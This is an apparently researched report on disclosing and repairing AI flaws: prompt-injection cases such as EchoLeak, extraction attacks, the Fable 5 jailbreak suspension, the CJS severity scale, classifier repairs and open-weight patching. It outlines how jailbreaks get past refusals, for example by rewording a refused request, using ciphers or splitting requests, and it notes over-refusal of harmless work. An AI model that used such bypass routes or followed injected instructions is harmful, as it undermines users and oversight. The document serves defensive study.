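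Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers, though outsiders can rarely check such a statement. ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent, sent stolen email data from OpenAI's servers, where a victim's own monitoring tools might never detect it, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). OpenAI received a report of the flaw in June 2025, fixed it in early August and acknowledged the fix in September.

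EchoLeak fits imperfectly into the CVE system. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3, while the NVD scored it at 7.5. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the listing from Spain's cybersecurity institute, classifies it as command injection, an older class of software weakness, rather than prompt injection.

Microsoft could fix the link filter and the misuse of the Teams address much as it would fix any other software, but it could not fix Copilot's tendency to follow instructions in emails the same way. Gruss traced that tendency to a basic design in which agents process trusted and untrusted text together, the same problem that Preamble had reported three years earlier. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar attack on Copilot from February 2024, which hid inbox data in a link and needed the victim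 to click on it. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

Similar flaws followed EchoLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another command injection that could disclose information from Copilot, again with a score of 9.3. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists one that scored 7.1 and required some action by the user. Microsoft fixed both. They may have taken different routes from EchoLeak, but if Microsoft had repaired the underlying weakness, it would not expect to keep issuing such records.

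### Reports that leave no trace

These cases are a biased sample of reported flaws and probably make disclosure look more successful than it is. Each is public because the finder wanted to publish and was able to. The academic cases also come from a small group of researchers. Eight of the ten people who wrote the ChatGPT extraction paper also worked on the model extraction paper, and A. Feder Cooper worked on both and on the book study. The model extraction team included employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the two developers whose interfaces it attacked. A stranger who writes to a general support address would probably get a different response.

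Quiet fixes are very hard for outsiders to detect. A developer can retrain a classifier after a report without telling anyone, and the finder may have signed a confidentiality agreement that covers even fixed flaws. Ignored reports are just as hard to count. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount. This is public only because he wrote about it the following August.

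Two other reports to OpenAI were rejected at first, and the flaws were acknowledged only because the researchers persisted. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API logs insecurely render AI outputs* describes a way to steal data through the page where developers review a model's conversations. Bugcrowd, the platform that screens reports for OpenAI, closed the report as "Not applicable" after four follow-ups, and OpenAI had not seen it. Once PromptArmor published, OpenAI confirmed the flaw and started on a fix. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, describes reporting that ChatGPT had leaked one user's data to another. After initially rejecting the report, Bugcrowd reopened it, rated it top priority and paid $2,000.

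Some cases become public through their consequences. An alleged jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the company explained the model's return in *Redeploying Fable 5*. Routine jailbreak reports are documented in much less detail. 0DIN (2026), which publishes advisories on AI models, lists one jailbreak as disclosed on December 18, 2025, and published on July 20, 2026. For another, it lists dates only three days apart, in February 2026. Deployers cannot tell from these dates when, or whether, any developer blocked either attack.

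Reported flaws were fixed less reliably in a larger sample than in the famous cases. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026) followed 1,359 reported vulnerabilities in AI applications. Developers began work on 1,089 of them (80.1%), but 18.2% of those remained exploitable afterwards. Roughly two thirds of the total therefore received a working fix, by a lenient test that only required the fix to block the reported route of attack. These flaws were in applications, where developers can often change ordinary code. The rate could well be lower for weaknesses in models themselves, but nobody has a comparable count.

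### The dates compared

In the five cases with the fullest records, the finder told the developer first and published roughly three to five months later. Except in the case of EchoLeak, nearly everything known about how the developers responded comes from the finders. In the documented repairs, developers changed an interface, blocked a prompt or fixed the software around the model, but none of these repairs removed the weakness from the model's weights. The repairs lasted longest where the attack depended on the interface or the surrounding software.

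| Case | Discovery | Notice | Fix | Publication | What the finders withheld | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in GPT-3 | May 3, 2022 | May 3, 2022 | No general fix | September 22, 2022 | The whole report, until the attack was already public | Models still confuse instructions with the text they read |
| Training-data extraction from ChatGPT | July 11, 2023; understood July 31 | August 30, 2023 | Block on the published attack; exact date unknown | November 28, 2023 | The findings, until the window closed | Memorized text |
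| Partial model extraction | Method in 2020; working attack in November 2023 | December 2023 | Google shortly before OpenAI, which acted on March 3, 2024 | March 11, 2024 | The width of gpt-3.5-turbo, permanently | The attack, at a higher cost |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | January 2025 | First attempt in April 2025; complete in May | June 11, 2025 | The attack chain, until after the fix | The mixing of trusted and untrusted text |
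| Book extraction from four models | August 2025 | September 9, 2025 | None confirmed; still worked on some systems on December 9 | January 2026 | Full text comparisons for copyrighted books | Memorized books |

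## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged, and by whom?

Engineers who disagree about how serious a software bug is can argue over its CVSS score. Jailbreaks had no such shared measure in June 2026, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was. Because of that disagreement, two of Anthropic's models were offline for almost three weeks.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

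On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. The safeguards mattered because Mythos was unusually good at hacking. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’* that it was the first model to complete both test ranges the UK's AI Security Institute uses to measure hacking ability.

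Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, found a way to make Fable 5 do security work that it normally refused. Their findings reached the Trump administration, partly through a call that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, made to the White House. According to Kahn, it was unclear why Amazon had tested the model or when it first contacted Anthropic. Anthropic may or may not have received the private notice that vendors are supposed to get under coordinated disclosure.

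On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model. US export rules treat giving a noncitizen access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so the directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

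Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government let some US organizations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks" by the department's export-control bureau, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available to the public again on July 1. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models, and that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose a license requirement.

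### Disagreement over the Amazon report

The most detailed public account of Amazon's findings comes from Katie Moussouris, who designed early bug bounties for Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic had privately asked for her opinion, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. According to *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, which she wrote for Luta Security, the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

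Moussouris called this ordinary defensive work and denied that it was a bypass. That goes a little too far, since Fable 5 refused one wording and accepted another. Whether it needed to refuse the first is harder to judge. Anthropic thought it mostly didn't. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and it had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its view, Amazon's technique got into the margin but did not reach the dangerous behavior beyond it.

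Anthropic supported this view by giving the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

These tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report did not require a model as capable as Fable 5, but they provide less evidence about what the technique could expose. The vulnerabilities were known or planted, and a weaker model's success with them does not show what Fable 5 would have found in harder code if someone had asked in the same way. Anthropic wrote that the technique had not exposed any capabilities unique to Mythos, but it did not describe trying the technique on vulnerabilities that only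 Mythos could find. That would have tested the government's worry more directly.

The government's reasoning is known mainly through unnamed sources. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, and that Amazon's concern was Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept. That concern is compatible with Moussouris's account, because a script that triggers a bug to test a patch can also demonstrate an attack on an unpatched machine. A senior official blamed the company's conduct and told Fox Business that Anthropic had been unwilling to address the concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The head of the export-control bureau later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

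The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic, which built them, reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but this is a secondhand summary. The Commerce Department had imposed the controls and was now lifting them, so CAISI's superiors also had reason to want the new safeguards to look good.

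Everyone in the dispute had a stake in it. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale. Amazon distributed the models and was a Glasswing partner. Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic had chosen her, she had signed an open letter against the controls, and her company sells help with handling vulnerabilities. She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, which makes it harder to dismiss her as an Anthropic partisan. According to Axios, the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", but that does not show that her account of the report is wrong.

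Moussouris was at least partly right about the downside of a fix. The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, by Anthropic's count, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defense. After the model returned, Moussouris still complained about "trigger-happy guardrails".

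### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers need a way to rank jailbreaks because they cannot eliminate them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Without an agreed ranking, developers don't know which reports to handle first and governments don't know when to step in.

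In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that is often wrong scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good answers.
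- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. The skill in question is skill with language models, since expertise in hacking counts under capability gain.
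- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder is keeping confidential, can score 0.

The grader scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 (informational). Otherwise, the grader adds up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. CJS-1 is low, CJS-2 medium, CJS-3 high and CJS-4 critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

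Adding the scores makes sense if each is roughly the logarithm of a risk factor, since adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the factors. But a sum does not fall to zero when one of its terms does, so without the separate rule for capability gain, a well-known, easy and broadly applicable jailbreak could score high even if attackers could find the information it produced in any textbook.

A grader can use judgment to raise the provisional level but not to lower it. The grader might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough on its own, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software. The grader might also raise it if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed ones.

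In Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, the top of the scale, and an attack on a database that appears in common tutorials gets CJS-0, the bottom (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

Amazon's finding would probably also be CJS-0 under the same rules, if Anthropic's tests with weaker models are right. The scale's first axis is essentially the argument that Anthropic had made against the suspension on June 12. The argument was reasonable before it became part of a scale, but this overlap is a reason to check the axis carefully.

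A jailbreak scores lower on the discoverability axis if the researcher reports it privately than if they post it online. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but if a developer also uses the score to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, researchers who report privately may wait longer for a fix. A developer could avoid this by also scoring each privately reported jailbreak as if it had leaked.

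### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell is a vulnerability in Log4j, a logging component used in a huge number of Java programs. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered the flaw in November 2021.

A jailbreak's severity depends partly on what other tools and models can already do. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find the Log4Shell vulnerability. In December 2021, assuming no other tool or model could find it, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. Today, every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain from the same behavior is zero, and the grader records CJS-0 without assessing anything further.

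Log4Shell's CVSS score, by contrast, is still 10, the maximum. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* explains that the base score reflects qualities of a vulnerability that stay constant over time and across users. The two results are compatible because Log4Shell is as dangerous as ever on an unpatched machine, but an attacker no longer needs a jailbroken model to find it.

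The current version of CVSS, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, also lets users refine a score with information about current threats and their own systems, but many organizations used the base score alone. Research cited by Resilient Cyber found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for US federal agencies with a decision framework called SSVC.

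Resilient Cyber expects the CJS scale to have similar problems because it doesn't account for where a model is used. Bieringer and colleagues had raised this issue earlier for AI flaws in general. Deployers could adjust the score for their own products, but Resilient Cyber doubts that most will do the extra work.

Other schemes grade AI flaws differently. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to cover a wider range of problems. *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), which tested one Google model and one OpenAI model, used a simpler score based only on how harmful each answer was.

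| Scheme | What it rates | Basis for the score | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score, 0 to 10 | A software vulnerability | Its constant qualities | FIRST, a US nonprofit |
| AIVSS, version 0.8 | Security flaws in AI systems, including poisoned data and misaligned agents | Severity and how easily attackers can exploit the flaw | OWASP |
| Severity Score, 1 to 5 | One answer from a model | How harmful the answer is | Researchers, for one experiment |
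| CJS, 0 to 4 | A jailbreak technique | Gain over other tools, breadth, ease of use and discoverability | Anthropic and its Glasswing partners |

A harmfulness score is easy to assign and does not change when a rival releases a new model. But a dangerous answer gets the same score whether or not the attacker could have found it in a library. The categories can also be confusing. In the 2025 experiment, a score of 2 is labeled "Safe Non-Compliance" but describes an answer that clearly violates policy.

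### A baseline that keeps moving

Comparing a jailbroken model with other available tools is the right way to measure the risk the jailbreak adds. The Log4Shell example is convincing because an attacker gains nothing from a jailbroken model that only does what an ordinary scanner can do. The comparison is less convincing when the other tools are also getting more dangerous.

Suppose five developers release equally capable models, and someone jailbreaks all of them. If graders compare each model with the other four in their jailbroken state, they may find no capability gain in any of them, although attackers can now do far more than they could a year earlier. A technique that works on every model could then score lower than one that works on a single model, even though anyone coordinating a response should treat the first as more severe. Graders should therefore compare a jailbroken model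 only with what rival models will do with their safeguards working. Anthropic made that kind of comparison on June 12, when it noted that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass.

Even this narrower baseline will rise. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months. Anthropic's own models have also kept improving. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 did at least as well as Mythos 5 across its internal cybersecurity tests. Once one developer releases a strong model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models become less severe on the CJS scale. The lower scores are correct in a narrow sense, because blocking Fable 5 does little to stop an attacker who can download an equally good model. But the scores could then fall while the overall danger rose, and a government that watched only the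 scores would miss the increase.

Graders could solve much of this problem by dating each score, naming the tools they used for comparison, and publishing a separate rating of how harmful the output is, so that readers would not mistake a drop from CJS-3 to CJS-0 for a fix.

### Developers as their own graders

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models, often with rubrics that outsiders cannot see. One company may put a flaw in its top category that another considers minor. Developers also like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to play down a successful attack. Even FAR.AI, a nonprofit led by Gleave that tests models for many developers before release, has found that companies listen but dispute the severity of what testers find.

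Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for an outside specialist to apply. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could ideally appeal to an independent expert. The developer's senior leadership would have to approve any decision to override the expert, and the developer would include these overrides in published statistics, so that habitual undergrading would hurt its reputation. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade reports for all developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in this system, since organizations like FAR.AI could gain work and influence from it, and one of Barton-Cooper's own reports went unanswered. Their proposal is still sensible. It resembles the adjudication panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed, but it would be easier to adopt because the developer would keep the final decision and only have to disclose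 when it overruled the expert.

The CJS draft partly meets this demand. Its rubric is public, and the rule against lowering a score prevents one obvious abuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft and want similar work on other catastrophic risks. But the developer still chooses the four scores, and a zero for capability gain is enough to decide the rating. Scorers can also disagree while using the same rubric, as Microsoft and the NVD did when they gave EchoLeak different CVSS scores.

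Some reports may never be graded because nobody reads them. In iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher says that Anthropic has not answered a July report on several ways around its chatbots' protections, which he described with collaborators from CERT at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. He also says that a jailbreak still works. This is only one side of the story.

The US government has been no more transparent about how it judges severity. It gave Anthropic no written explanation of its concern on June 12. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A vulnerability clearinghouse planned under a June 2026 executive order might eventually grade some jailbreaks, though Axios reported doubts about whether the administration still had enough cybersecurity talent.

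The main development since July is a CVSS-style rating system that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. These criteria closely match three of the four CJS axes. The Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director, Meserole (2026). The Forum's involvement could give more developers a common vocabulary, but its members would still be writing the rules for grading their own models.

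Resilient Cyber would prefer that a body such as OWASP maintain the scale, because people will always doubt the credibility of a framework owned by the companies it evaluates. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of OWASP's AIVSS project, so he is recommending an organization he works with, but the project's founders also include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency.

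An outside grader could check capability gain without seeing a developer's confidential data. The grader would need the original report and access to rival models, and could then give those models the same tasks, as Anthropic did in June. Security experts could not do this during the suspension because almost none had seen Amazon's report. Most signers of the open letter relied on Moussouris's description and their own experience with other models.

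## How does a developer fix a flaw in a model it hosts?

Once a developer accepts that a report is serious, it can change the interface, add or retrain a classifier, give the model more safety training, restrict accounts, or withdraw the model. Because the developer hosts the model, any repair reaches every user at once.

Changing the interface works against attacks that depend on a particular feature, as partial model extraction did. The main drawback is for honest customers who relied on the feature. It does little against a jailbreak, which needs only the text box that everyone uses.

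A developer can respond to a jailbreak by retraining the classifier that protects the model, which costs far less than retraining the model itself. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the process. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", a set of rules about what to block and allow, and asked experts to comment. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. This took several weeks because they were changing what the classifier blocked across a whole field. A repair aimed at one technique can be quicker, and Anthropic had its new classifier for Amazon's technique within three weeks of the suspension. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

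Some classifier repairs take less than a day. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that sells a classifier to businesses. Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each new threat. Now they spend about two hours confirming the problem and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then take five hours to write roughly 4,000 more, half of them harmless. The system spends another three hours discarding bad examples and selecting those that are hard for the current classifier. Training takes about six hours, which brings the total to 16, or 24 if the new version needs another round of correction.

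Further safety training changes the main model's own tendency to refuse. It suits a weakness that appears across many subjects and wordings, but Ming and colleagues note that repeatedly retraining a large model is expensive. The developer also has to test the model again, since the training may change how it answers unrelated questions. For these reasons, it often makes sense to save this repair for the next version. Safety training also does not reliably remove what a model has memorized, as the ChatGPT extraction case showed.

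Restricting accounts suits attacks that take many attempts. An account that sends thousands of slightly altered requests for the same book is fairly easy to notice. A ban takes effect immediately, but someone has to spot the attack first, and the attacker may open another account. Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this has hurt it with customers. A developer can also loosen safeguards for people it has checked. Anthropic's verification program, for example, gives life scientists more permissive biology safeguards.

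### Blocking one example and closing a class

Suppose a researcher reports a prompt that hides a harmful request in a simple cipher. A filter that looks for that exact text will stop the researcher's prompt, but an attacker can put a different request into the same cipher. To fix the underlying flaw, the developer has to block other harmful requests in that cipher, and ideally in ciphers nobody has reported yet.

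*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of a class of jailbreaks a developer could block after seeing only a few examples. The team chose six known jailbreak strategies and three models, GPT-4o and two small open ones, with a classifier screening the requests to each. They gave the defense one or more successful examples of each strategy. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, asking for other kinds of harmful help, and the defense learned from these along with harmless requests. The team then attacked again with both the same strategies and modified versions, such as a cipher strategy that used a different code.

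Of the five defenses compared, retraining the classifier worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of attacks like those it had seen by a factor of more than 240, and of modified attacks by a factor of more than 15. Without the imitations, about 12% of all the attacks still succeeded after retraining, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Another defense, which used a language model to write text-matching rules, cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but it did considerably worse on modified attacks because its rules mostly matched the examples themselves.

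The modified attacks were variants of the same six strategies, so the experiment does not show how a classifier would handle a new technique. The attackers also did not study the retrained classifier and look for a way around it. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could detect successful jailbreaks afterwards, and they warned that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can cause great harm. Rapid response works better against misuse that needs a long series of answers, because the developer can step in partway through.

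### How well repairs have held up

Sangfor's records are good evidence that a repair can last through later updates. Between April and June 2026, its system closed 14 of 15 new threats. Ming and colleagues followed six of them through six versions of the classifier, using a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests. For harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, the score rose from 73 to 97 after the repair and was still 96 five versions later. The repair probably lasted because Sangfor trains each version afresh on the data from every earlier repair.

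The repairs did much less for threats Sangfor had not yet addressed. Five updates aimed at other problems raised the score for requests disguised in mathematical notation from 58 to only 69, while the update aimed at that disguise raised it to 97. A developer that repairs one class of threat well may therefore still need someone to report the next one.

The system failed on an attack in a language with little training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found a similar weakness in its classifier, which adapted slowly and less fully to attacks that used Zulu or a common text encoding. Sangfor employees co-wrote the study of their own product, but the larger limitation is that the test attacks stayed the same after each repair, while real attackers can change theirs.

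Defenses can do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), attacks designed to evade one detector succeeded 81% of the time on one older open model and 90% on another, and the detector caught almost none of them.

Anthropic had to redesign its classifiers after finding two new kinds of attack in its own testing. One scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, and the other made the model disguise its answer. The old system used separate classifiers for requests and answers, so a disguised answer could look harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, a classifier that reads the answer together with the request.

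Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. At the old rate, they would have found about four in the new system, so chance could explain the difference. They found five in 569,000 queries to a later version built on the same idea, compared with about 11 expected at the old rate, so chance is a less likely explanation there. In more than 1,700 hours of testing on the final system, no single attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the intermediate version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

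### The cost of blocking harmless requests

Suppose a chatbot receives a million harmless requests a day, and a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, or 1,000. If the developer makes the classifier stricter and it wrongly blocks 0.5%, the number rises to 5,000. The extra 4,000 a day add up to nearly 1.5 million a year.

Suppose that 100 harmful requests also arrive each day, and that the stricter classifier catches 99 of them instead of 90. It stops nine more harmful requests but also blocks 4,000 more harmless ones, or about 440 for each additional harmful request stopped. That is a good trade if one of the nine could help someone make a biological weapon, but a bad one if all nine are for rude poems.

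*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first version of these classifiers refused an additional 0.38% of conversations in a sample of 5,000 and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of real traffic. At a million requests a day, those rates would amount to 3,800 and 500 requests, though some of them may have been harmful. The first rate is rough because 0.38% of 5,000 is only 19 conversations.

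The newer system needs less computing power because it works in two stages. A very small classifier checks every exchange using the main model's internal activity, and a second classifier that needs more computing power checks only the exchanges that seem suspicious. When the small classifier wrongly flags a harmless request, the result is usually some extra computing time and not a refusal.

An overall rate can hide a concentration of wrongful refusals in one subject. If all 5,000 wrongly blocked requests in the example were among 20,000 questions about computer security, a quarter of those questions would be blocked. Fable 5's classifier for Amazon's technique caused this kind of problem for programmers.

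Better training data can sometimes help a developer's classifier catch more attacks while blocking fewer harmless requests. Making an existing classifier stricter also catches more attacks, but it blocks more harmless requests. Sangfor's system trains on harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. For example, a request for material that discourages gambling resembles a request for help with gambling. In Sangfor's gambling test, the share of harmful requests the system caught rose from 43% to 99%, while the share of harmless requests it blocked fell from 18% to 1.5%.

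### Withdrawing a model or holding it back

Withdrawing the model makes sense when a flaw is too dangerous to leave open while staff work on a classifier. This immediately stops every attack on the hosted model, but also all legitimate use. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June but objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

A developer can also withdraw a model from one subject. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions diverted to a weaker model. Users still got answers, but many had asked about ordinary matters such as lab results. The August update to the biology classifier reduced these diversions by about 85%. Anthropic believed the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards.

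On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Anthropic had found them "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause delayed some launches, and Anthropic will judge for itself when the classifiers are good enough to end it. Unlike the other repairs, holding a model back gives the public no chance to exploit the flaw.

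### Whether jailbreaks can be fixed

In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google doubts that jailbreaks can be fully mitigated, since any model may have an infinite number of them. Google has also argued that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote that statement and reject it because some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

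Google seems to use "fix" as a software engineer would, to mean that the weakness is gone. By that standard, it is probably right. Anthropic, which advertises its repairs, also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. Barton-Cooper and Gleave use "fix" to mean that the reported technique and its close variants fail most of the time. Developers have achieved this in as little as 16 hours and as long as a few weeks. Answering a single report is therefore not really "long-term" work, but the underlying problem is long-term, because attackers can look for another class of attack after each repair.

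Developers can also struggle to tell where a class ends. Google complains that it cannot easily tell when two jailbreaks are duplicates, which matters for a program that pays the first person to report each one. This also complicates repairs, because staff who cannot tell whether two reports describe the same weakness will struggle to tell whether they have fixed it.

Developers do not always fix the flaws they could. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which researchers reported that an invisible change to a text could disrupt several commercial language systems. Most of the providers had not fixed the flaw at the time.

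Much of the disagreement would be easier to settle if developers published three numbers with each repair: how often the reported technique still works, how often new variants work, and how many more harmless requests the model now refuses. Anthropic gave only the first number when it announced its repair for Amazon's technique.

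## Why can a flaw in released weights not be patched?

Anthropic could block Amazon's technique for every Fable 5 user at once because the model runs on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control. A developer that releases open weights gives up that control, so even if it trains a corrected model, it cannot install that model on other people's computers.

### Files without an update channel

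Weights are files of numbers, and anyone who downloads them has a complete copy that runs without contacting the developer. A phone maker can update phones it sold years ago because each phone regularly checks the company's servers for new software. A downloaded model normally has no such update check. Some programs that load models do look for newer files on a hub (a website where developers publish weights), but the user can turn this off, and a machine without internet access can't download them.

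The repairs that work for hosted models are therefore much weaker here. If the developer removes the weights from a hub, nobody can download them there, but existing copies keep working and anyone who has one can upload it elsewhere. The developer can publish a classifier to go with the model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it, and although a bank probably will, a scammer won't. The developer also can't ban accounts or limit requests when people run the model on their own computers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible and argues that this makes every precaution before release more important.

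Further safety training produces a better model, but people keep using the old one. Users downloaded Meta's 2024 models, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, more than 500 million times in 2025 (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025), even though Meta released a newer family, Llama 4, that April. Some users had reason to stay with the older models, which came in much smaller sizes. A deployer that has tested its product on one model also has reason to be careful about switching, since the new one may answer differently.

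The developer also cannot see what happens to the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that there is no central point from which to observe how people use, adapt or redistribute a model after downloading it. A developer with a correction to announce has no complete list of users to send it to and cannot count how many have installed it.

### Copies of copies

Many people run a derivative of the model rather than the developer's original files. Derivatives are made by fine-tuning the model (training it further for a particular purpose), merging it with another model, or compressing it to fit on a smaller computer. All three methods start from the original weights and keep most of what the model has learned, usually including its weaknesses.

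Suppose a developer learns that its model often follows hostile instructions hidden in documents, and publishes a corrected version. A small firm had fine-tuned the old version to answer tax questions, a volunteer had compressed the firm's model, and an accountant's office runs the compressed copy. For the office to get the correction, the firm has to fine-tune the corrected model, the volunteer has to compress the result, and the office has to install it. If any of them has lost interest, the office keeps running the flawed model. Such chains are not rare. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face, a widely used hub, went to models at least two steps removed from an original.

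The Chinese company Alibaba, for example, had released more than 460 models in its Qwen family by August 2026, according to Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). Users had downloaded Qwen models about 2.045 billion times from Hugging Face that year, and more than 3 billion times in total across all platforms, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

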